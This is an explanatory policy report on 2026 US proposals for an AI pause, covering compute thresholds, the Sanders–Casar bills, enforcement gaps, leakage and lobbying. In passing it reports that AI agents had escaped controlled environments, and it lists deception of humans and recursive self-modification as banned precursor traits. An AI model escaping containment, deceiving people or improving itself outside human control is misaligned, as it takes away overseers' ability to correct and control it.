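# Political Compromise over an AI Pause, and Whether a Partial Pause Can Be Worse Than None

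## What is a partial pause, and what is it compared with?

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a temporary legal or voluntary stop to a defined AI activity that ends on a set date or when a set condition is met. Most proposals would pause the training of models more capable than any that exist. Supporters want time for researchers to work out how to keep such systems under control and for governments to write rules. Opponents fear losing the benefits of AI and falling behind rival countries. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the idea to a wide audience, and in September 2026 members of both houses of the United States Congress introduced bills that would write a pause into law.

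Most bills change as legislators bargain over them. Bargaining can dilute a bill, keeping its aim but weakening its scope, duties, penalties or timing. It can also redirect the bill towards a different target, such as electricity prices instead of dangerous capabilities. A pause could end up covering only some countries, developers or activities, or having nobody to enforce it. Such a partial pause might still lower the danger, or it might raise it. People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about which is more likely, partly because they mean different things by the same words.

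### Training compute and the frontier

A developer trains a model by running data through specialised chips, which adjust its numerical parameters (its weights) step by step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, written as a power of ten. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. The House pause bill of 2026 would set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of California's, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

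Lawmakers use compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. But compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years at the low estimate, and in under seven months at the high one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that a cap on training compute does not stop progress by itself, because training data and algorithms keep improving.

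In this report, a frontier developer is a company or state programme building AI systems at or near the highest current capability. SB 53 defines the term by training compute instead. It covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A firm that reached the frontier with less compute would fall outside the law's definition.

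Training is only one use of chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers (inference), capability research and safety research, which all compete for the same machines. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. This matters for enforcement because inspectors could plausibly watch the places where training happens, but watching every place that could run a finished model is much harder.

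### Pause, ban, regulation, pacing

A ban is a prohibition with no planned end. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026 contains both a ban and a pause. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the bill as prohibiting artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across most fields, and halting advanced development until federal safety rules exist. The distinction between a ban and a pause can be unclear. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, with 134,015 signatures, which calls for a "prohibition" on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Because this prohibition would end if those conditions were met, it is a pause of unknown length.

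Ordinary safety regulation lets AI development continue but imposes duties on developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. None of these duties requires them to stop a training run. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes this approach as starting with transparency to build evidence for later rules without freezing the technology.

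In 2026 a third word, "pacing", came into use for measures that slow development without necessarily stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists four in *How to pace the US frontier*. The first is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The second sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, and leaves the rest for capabilities. The third lets companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The fourth caps the risk each company may run per month, as judged by outside assessors. The Institute for Progress uses "pacing" to mean moving resources away from risky work, but only after automated AI research crosses a danger threshold.

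### The letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not act quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures.

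The Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) a week later. The institute did not want to halt AI research in general or products already on the market. It suggested a compute threshold as one way to define "more powerful than GPT-4", and said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It also conceded that some signatories did not fully agree with the letter.

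Later in 2023, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing among forecasters, activists and others worried about AI, many of whom had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, reported that the organisers could find nobody to argue for the six-month version. He called the letter "such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it", and thought people had signed it to support one of the positions it compromised between. His account covers one small community, and most of the signatories took no part in the debate. Still, the compromise he describes was made before any legislator or lobbyist had worked on the text.

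Alexander gave reasons for the lack of takers. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might have no effect. It might also do harm. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, which would create a compute overhang. This is computing capacity that accumulates while its use is restricted and that developers can use at once when the restriction ends. The companies that cared most about safety would also be the most likely to comply.

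Participants preferred other kinds of pause. One is what Alexander calls a surgical pause, in which the leading laboratories wait until dangerous AI is close and then stop only as long as their lead over competitors allows. Another is a regulatory pause, which lasts until a competent agency exists. The House bill of 2026 roughly takes this form.

### What a pause can leave out

A partial pause can be compared with the complete pause that Holden Karnofsky described in *We're Not Ready* (2023), which he would choose if everyone shared his view of the risks. It would be global and backed by regulation. It would stop general improvements to AI beyond the state of the art, production of more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and algorithmic research that contributes significantly to such improvements. Work could resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible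 risk of catastrophe, and would stop again before the risk became more than negligible. He thought this cycle might plausibly last decades.

If a pause leaves out some countries, the restricted work may move to them. Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that reappears where the restriction does not apply. How much a country gives up by pausing alone depends on two quantities that people often confuse. Its lead is the number of months since it had the follower's present capability. Catch-up time is the number of months the follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates a lead of four to eight months for the leading country and a catch-up time of about a year. The two can differ partly because of diffusion, the progress a follower gains from the leader's ideas, models or methods. A leader that has paused supplies fewer of these.

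A pause with a revenue test or a high threshold leaves out smaller firms, and a state can use secrecy to keep its own projects out of the pause. Barnett observes that governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes, and that this causes trouble even where no secret programme exists, because rivals cannot confirm that there isn't one.

The choice of which activities to restrict leaves more room for gaps than any other choice. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists training, inference and post-training (the improvement of a model after its main training run) separately among the activities a government may need the power to restrict, along with chip production and algorithmic research. A ban on large training runs leaves developers free to refine existing models, write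 better algorithms and buy chips, and it doesn't cover any dangerous model that already exists.

How long a pause lasts depends partly on what ends it. A fixed date lets developers plan, but the pause then ends regardless of progress on safety. A condition such as "until the rules are ready" can be declared met early under pressure, or never be met. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China pause together from 2035 to 2040, with declared compute, inspectors counting chips, and training only in audited clusters.

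Those inspections are a form of verification, the checks one party uses to confirm that another is keeping to a pause. Barnett and colleagues rate periodic data-centre inspections, shipment tracking and whistleblower channels as ready for use, but find that chips designed to enforce usage rules themselves do not yet have even functional prototypes. What a regulator has to check depends on the pause's design. In Gan's comparison, a pause that sends all compute to customers requires proof only that no compute trains or improves models. If the freed compute goes to safety research instead, someone has to confirm that it is really used for that.

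### Karnofsky's four outcomes and two cases

Karnofsky's worry was that campaigning for the complete pause might produce something else. He listed four possibilities:

- Some countries pause and others do not, and many researchers move to where they can keep scaling.
- Governments temporarily ban large training runs but leave post-training, algorithms and hardware alone. When the ban ends, or a new method slips past it, progress is much faster than it would have been, in a more intense international race.
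- The rules have enough loopholes to work as an honour system. People who worry about the risks leave AI development, and people who worry less race ahead.
- No regulation passes, or it aims at the wrong thing, for instance restricting the deployment of language models but not their training, with the same shift in who does the work.

The last item need not contain a pause at all. Karnofsky asked whether campaigning for a pause is wise, given what might come of it. A legislator deciding whether to vote for a weak bill faces a narrower choice, and an argument against campaigning is not necessarily an argument against voting for the bill.

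He then contrasted two cases. He thought a legislated US moratorium on training runs above a threshold in line with the best models of the day would probably be good. It would have broad public support and the implicit intention of lasting until scientists could convincingly bound the risks. He held this view even if international enforcement showed no sign of progress, domestic enforcement began weak, and hardware, algorithms and post-training went unrestricted. He thought a pause would be bad if it came by executive order, was likely to end when the other party took power, had spotty enforcement, and left hardware and algorithms unrestricted.

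The two cases have nearly identical gaps. They differ in legal footing and public support, and therefore in how likely the pause is to last until someone fills those gaps. Karnofsky hoped that the statute would signal to other countries how serious the threat was, and that better enforcement and protective measures would follow. Without that signal, the first case would look much more like the second.

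He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said he had "very low confidence" in the favourable verdict and called the unfavourable one a guess. The conflict of interest matters most for another part of the essay, where he recommends responsible scaling policies as a compromise. Under these policies, companies themselves set the conditions for stopping, and a commenter asked whether his interests had shaped that preference. His interests give less reason to discount his favourable view of a moratorium that would bind those same companies.

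### Three meanings of "worse"

The most serious objection to a partial pause is that it could make catastrophe more likely than no pause would. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by one of the writers of the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, explains how this could happen: an ineffective pause can use up the political will for a better one or the lead over other actors, or it can leave more compute in the world for a faster and more dangerous surge later. It nevertheless estimates the chance of a great future at 20 percent with no slowdown, 50 percent with a crude ten-year slowdown under harsh compute caps, and 95 percent with a well-run one. These are the writer's personal estimates, and the middle one assumes that the caps hold for ten years, so it supports a crude but well-enforced pause more than a poorly enforced one.

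A pause can also be worse than none in the everyday sense that it sacrifices something and achieves nothing. Alexander's point about preparation time is a mild version, in which even the loss is small. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory spends seven and a half months learning about safety before it resumes its old development path, and its customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of its services over five years. That delay provides protection if the safety research works. A pause under which the risky work moves abroad could cause a similar loss without providing any protection. Gan counts service value and catastrophe risk separately, which is sensible here too, since a pause can waste money without endangering anyone.

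The remaining objection is that a weak pause may cause a stronger measure to fail later, either by satisfying the public or by discrediting the idea. Karnofsky saw this risk in the company policies he favoured, which governments might accept in place of regulation. He judged it fairly low because he thought politicians would treat the industry's version as a minimum where tougher rules had support. A partial pause could lower the risk of catastrophe today and still be worse than no pause if it displaced a measure that would have lowered the risk much further.

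### What counts as "none"

Even without a pause, AI developers face some rules. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares it with New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. The Standard reports that, at the federal level, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released but includes some national security measures.

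Companies have also made their own promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Meta with a clear commitment to stop developing a model that reaches Meta's critical risk threshold if the company cannot reduce the danger, but criticises it for not saying what would happen to models already released. Such a promise is weaker than a statute because the company can rewrite it, but a legal pause adds little where developers would have stopped anyway.

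The existing rules matter most if a pause would replace them. Congress could attach preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter, and a weak federal pause would then have to make up for whatever California and New York lost. AI development would also continue without a pause. Gan cites a doubling of training compute about every six months since the early 2010s, so a pause that begins in 2027 should be compared with what developers would have built by the time it ends. For the first two meanings of "worse", the comparison is with that projected path, including its state laws and company promises, and a pause is better than none if it removes more risk than it adds. The third meaning also requires guessing which stronger law might have passed, how soon, and with what probability.

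## What would the pause bills of 2026 do?

Two bills that came before the United States Congress in 2026 would impose an AI pause. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from March, would halt the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers where developers train and run their models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September, would halt the development of large models and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders sponsored both, the second with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

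### The data centre moratorium

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) applies to all the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. Such a site counts as an AI data centre if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if its power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either liquid cooling or the wiring to deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

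The power and cooling test applies whether or not a site runs AI, so a university supercomputer could meet it. But an inspector can apply the test from engineering drawings, without knowing what customers do with the machines. Counting connected sites as one keeps a company from dividing a campus into small parcels to avoid the test. A company that scattered small sites across the country would still escape it, though, and the government would then have to show that each site ran AI at scale.

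From the day the bill became law, construction and upgrading could neither start nor continue, so half-built data centres would stand unfinished. The bill does not define "upgrading", so it is unclear whether owners could still replace old chips with new ones, which can multiply a building's computing capacity. A court might treat such a replacement as an upgrade, because the bill's definition of a data centre includes the server racks. If owners may still replace chips, capacity would keep growing inside existing buildings, up to the limit of their power supply.

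Existing data centres would keep running. Companies could use them to train larger models than before, refine old ones, improve their algorithms and release the results without any new review. This gap is the opposite of the one Karnofsky feared, because S. 4214 restricts the supply of hardware but not training.

The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions:

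- The federal government reviews AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth that AI companies generate.
- New data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive government subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities they affect can approve or reject them.

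One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. This keeps the decision with Congress, because no agency could declare the conditions met. But Congress can always repeal an earlier statute, so a later majority could lift the moratorium without meeting the listed conditions, provided the president signed.

The list matters more as a guide to what supporters might accept in a bargain, and most of it has little to do with catastrophe. The opening findings of S. 4214 cite ten prominent people, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, on the dangers of AI. Six of the ten entries concern jobs or automation, and only Hinton's gives a probability of human extinction (10 to 20 percent). The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's finances, water, energy, emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, jobs,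 local agreements and subsidies. The reports would not have to cover the number of chips on a site or the models trained there. A compromise that protected electricity customers and dropped the review of AI products would therefore keep much of the bill's detail while giving up its only condition about dangerous AI. The bill makes this kind of redirection easy because its text already includes those other aims.

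The bill's enforcement provisions are weak. The Secretary of Energy may issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, but is not required to inspect. The bill sets no fines or prison terms. The government could presumably ask a court to halt an illegal project, but a company that finished building before anyone acted would risk little beyond its next permit.

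The bill tries to prevent leakage through an export ban. The Commerce Department would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage systems to any country without "comparable" laws if the hardware is for use in AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI at scale. The ban also covers re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. If the ban worked, developers could not simply order the same American hardware for a site abroad.

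But a foreign country's laws must be comparable to the laws that would end the American moratorium, which the United States has not passed. A country that had stopped building data centres could fail this test because it had no rules on union jobs or electricity bills, and a country with such rules could pass and keep building. Few countries, if any, would qualify on the first day, so the ban would hit close allies as well as China. The ban would also continue after the moratorium ended. The Commerce Department would decide which laws are comparable, so an administration hostile to the ban could easily make it ineffective.

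### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their second bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. By the day of introduction, the sponsors had narrowed their description of what they would ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary that went with the announcement, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' later release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

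The September 3 wording could have permanently banned systems that equal people at many tasks, which is roughly what AI companies say they are trying to build next and what some would argue they have already built. The later wording refers to systems that surpass people at most tasks, a more distant target. Both wordings come from summaries rather than statutory language, so the bill itself may have changed less than they suggest. Still, the sponsors' public position changed in three weeks, before any committee had worked on the text.

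The pause has a more measurable boundary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports a threshold of 10^25 operations, taken from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a model poses systemic risk, but it imposes safety duties rather than a stop. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the bill is stricter than the 2023 letter because it would stop a company from training even another GPT-4 in the same way. It would also cover developers well behind the frontier, making it harder for smaller companies to catch up while the leaders wait.

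Because the definition describes a system, further work on a model already above the threshold would plausibly count as developing an advanced system. Read that way, the pause would cover fine-tuning and other post-training that a ban on large training runs would miss. Training smaller models would remain legal, and so would research on algorithms, as long as nobody applied it to a system above the threshold. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

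The bill also restricts what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a measure that falls between the pause and the permanent ban. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these traits, which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign, which sounds milder. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Casar saying the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. If this is a true ban, it may matter more than the compute threshold, since it would apply to a dangerous model however little compute its developer had used. It would also be harder to enforce than the threshold.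 An inspector can estimate training compute from records, but "deceive humans" could describe a great many existing chatbots or almost none, depending on the test.

The sponsors present the bill as a way to make companies keep their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if a model's capabilities outpaced their safeguards. The comparison is loose because those commitments depended on a company's own finding that a model had become too dangerous, while the bill's pause would apply to every developer above the threshold, including one with excellent safeguards.

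The penalties are much heavier than those in S. 4214. Individuals could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, this applies to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside companies, who violate the law recklessly. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive intended to break the law. Under what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and the government could seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation.

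None of the sponsors' summaries mentions an exemption for defence or research. The ban applies to any "person or entity", but courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes the federal government. Whether the bill would bind a military or intelligence laboratory therefore depends on how it defines "entity". Even if it did, the Justice Department would be very unlikely to prosecute another part of the same government, so only inspectors and congressional oversight could prevent a secret government project.

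Under the bill, the new department would work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence, and American policy would favour coordination with allies and export controls. The domestic pause would take effect regardless of progress on these measures. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

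### Ending the pause, or prolonging it

As Stan describes it, the pause would begin at once and last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

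This would largely let the president decide when the pause ends. The president would nominate the department's head and, through that person, control how fast it hired and wrote rules. In a September 2026 speech to the United Nations General Assembly, quoted by Common Dreams, President Donald Trump said his government would "encourage" superintelligence, "not rein it in". An administration with that view could appoint a small staff, call the department complete, publish a few undemanding rules and grant charters to every applicant. That would comply with the law, and the pause might last only months.

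Neglect, by contrast, would prolong the pause. The department would never be ready if the president nominated nobody, the Senate confirmed nobody, or Congress provided no money. Taken literally, the "fully staffed" condition might never be met, since every large agency has vacancies. An administration that wanted to keep the pause could cause the same delays on purpose. Companies could sue to force the department to issue its rules, but such cases are slow, and a court cannot hire a department's staff. A president who opposed the pause would therefore have to build the regulator to end it, which makes this condition a better safeguard against inaction than a fixed expiry date. It offers little protection against a department set up in bad faith.

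A president could also leave the pause in law but decline to enforce it. In January 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce, at first for 75 days, a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. He extended the order several times. Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their app stores for almost four weeks, until the Justice Department assured them in writing that they would face no liability. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so an AI executive who violated the pause under one president could be prosecuted under the next and face a 20-year sentence. Some companies would probably comply anyway, starting with the more cautious ones.

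An administration could not lawfully end the data centre moratorium without Congress, but could let companies ignore it with little consequence. It could end the September bill's pause by its own actions, but companies that resumed work before then would take a serious risk.

### Milder bills and local moratoria

A bill can also let development continue but give the government a standby power to suspend it, as the FRONTIER Act would. If the administration does nothing, the pause continues under the Sanders and Casar bill but never starts under a standby power. A standby power does much less harm if AI turns out to be safe, and it could allow the surgical pause that Alexander described, close to the moment of danger. However, it depends on an official recognising that moment and being willing to act.

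The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, goes less far. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines on how organisations can safely deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary. Existing federal policy is also voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a June 2026 executive order that lets frontier developers choose whether to share models with the government before release. The same article reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills, after AI agents had escaped from controlled environments. Their request shows some bipartisan support for oversight, but that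 falls far short of support for a pause.

States and cities can stop data centres without waiting for Congress, because they control land use and most building permits. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium after residents objected to a proposed data centre, partly out of concern for their drinking water. Such a moratorium addresses a local complaint fairly well but does almost nothing about dangerous AI, since the developer can train the same model in a data centre in the next county. A council vote or ballot measure against a data centre is also weak evidence that voters want a pause on AI development, since they may only want to avoid higher electricity bills.

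S. 4214 would link local opposition to data centres with concern about AI risk. The bill would keep its federal moratorium in place until, among other conditions, a law lets affected communities approve or reject each new data centre. Local objections over water, noise and power prices would then keep slowing the growth of American computing capacity, even if the people raising them had never thought about AI risk.

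### Votes, vetoes and the calendar

Neither bill is likely to pass in its present form. The Senate referred S. 4214 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Sanders introduced it. Tom's Guide reports that the September bill is still in committee. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, where members have struggled to agree even on much weaker AI rules.

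The bills also have little time, because any that have not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee. They can also rewrite it first, so the next version may contain concessions that nobody has had to vote for. Sanders and Casar said their bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party retook both chambers in the November midterm elections.

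Winning majorities in both chambers would not be enough to enact a pause. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. No party has held that many seats in both chambers since the 1960s. Before 2029, then, a federal pause needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes, and its supporters would have to offer something in return for either.

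| Measure | What it covers | What it omits | How the government would enforce it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Building and upgrading AI data centres; exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws | Training, post-training and release of models in existing data centres | Subpoenas, inspections and conditions on future permits; no stated fine or prison term | A later act of Congress; the export ban has no end date |
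| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Development of systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Smaller models; developers abroad | Up to 20 years in prison, loss of authorisation, forfeiture | A fully staffed department with clear rules, followed by charters |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Systems that exceed people in most domains or could disempower humanity | Developers abroad, until other countries agree | The same penalties; supervised destruction of the system | No planned end |
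| Stop Rogue AI Act | Guidelines for deploying AI agents safely | Any limit on training | None; the guidelines are voluntary | Not a pause |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Sharing of frontier models with the government before release | Any duty to share, delay or stop | None; participation is voluntary | Not a pause |
| St. Charles moratorium (2025) | New data centres in one city | Building elsewhere; all AI development | Refusal of local permits | One year |

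## Who is pressing for and against a pause, and what could be traded?

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, as Sanders and Casar had hoped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the party in the Congress that meets in January 2027. Even if every Democratic senator backed a pause, the party would need four Republicans to end debate, and President Trump could veto the result. Supporters of a pause therefore need help from opponents, who will ask for something in return.

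### What each side wants

Sanders and Casar want a pause that binds every developer above their threshold. Casar rejects voluntary commitments. He told Roll Call and other reporters that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Other leading Democrats have promised much less. Incoming committee chairs plan to investigate AI companies, but the party has not settled who would write AI laws. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that some future chairs are lobbying against it to protect their committees' powers. Representative Ro Khanna of California wants an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

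Trump calls the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* But he wants a federal AI law, mainly to override state laws. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Some Republicans are open to binding rules, though. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, have been revising a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Politico's unnamed sources said drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

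In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI called for slower AI development, though this does not commit them to any bill. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), their companies, along with Meta and Nvidia, promised the White House later that month that they would adopt internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. OpenAI has also talked with officials about antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Developers might need such protection to coordinate a slowdown, so Congress could offer it in a bargain with little risk to safety.

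Chip designers and cloud companies profit from new data centres, so the data centre moratorium threatens them more directly than the September bill does. Nvidia also wants to sell abroad. After months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. But a year later, the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

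Local groups mostly want control over what companies build near them. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Concern about jobs reaches well beyond the left. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies urging Trump to listen to workers, religious Americans and the child-safety movement. The data centre moratorium's condition about union jobs offers labour unions a concrete gain that a pause on training does not.

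Safety organisations disagree about what to do about AI. The Future of Life Institute wants superintelligence prohibited for now. The Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for acting but declined to endorse their ban. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, asked for "a more measured approach" and has called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China. A senator who wanted to vote for a weaker measure could cite him.

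### How much the companies spend

The advocacy group Issue One compiled the totals below, in millions of dollars, from the spending disclosures that companies must file when they lobby the federal government. The totals cover everything a company lobbies about, including taxes and children's safety. The 2025 column comes from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and the 2026 column from its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

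| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | almost 6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.62 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | about 3 |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | outside the count | 1.97 |

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Amazon's 2025 lobbying spending at $17.89 million and gives a lower figure for Alphabet than Issue One does. Estimates for Nvidia also differ, with Infobae putting its 2025 spending at $6 million. Part of the difficulty is that Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's definition. All three set quarterly records between July and September 2026, when Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million.

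These sums are small for such companies, and the two that build the most advanced models still spend far less than Meta. In a separate count, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) puts Washington lobbyists' fees for AI-related work in 2025 at almost $130 million.

Election spending grew faster. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated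 with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the Public First network $1 million.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours regulation, spent more than $63 million on the midterms, compared with at least $54 million by Leading the Future. Stan cites a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, from a tracker that counts only House and Senate seats. On either count, Steinhauser exaggerated when he complained, in remarks quoted by Infobae, that all the money was on the side of no regulation. But Public First doesn't campaign for a pause, and much of its support comes from a company whose AI development a pause would stop.

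### What the money bought

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated a prominent opponent without electing an ally, though other legislators may have taken his loss as a warning.

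Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when NDTV Profit made this count. The comparison makes Leading the Future look more effective than it was, because it spent heavily on candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In one such race, for the Senate in South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, but she lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

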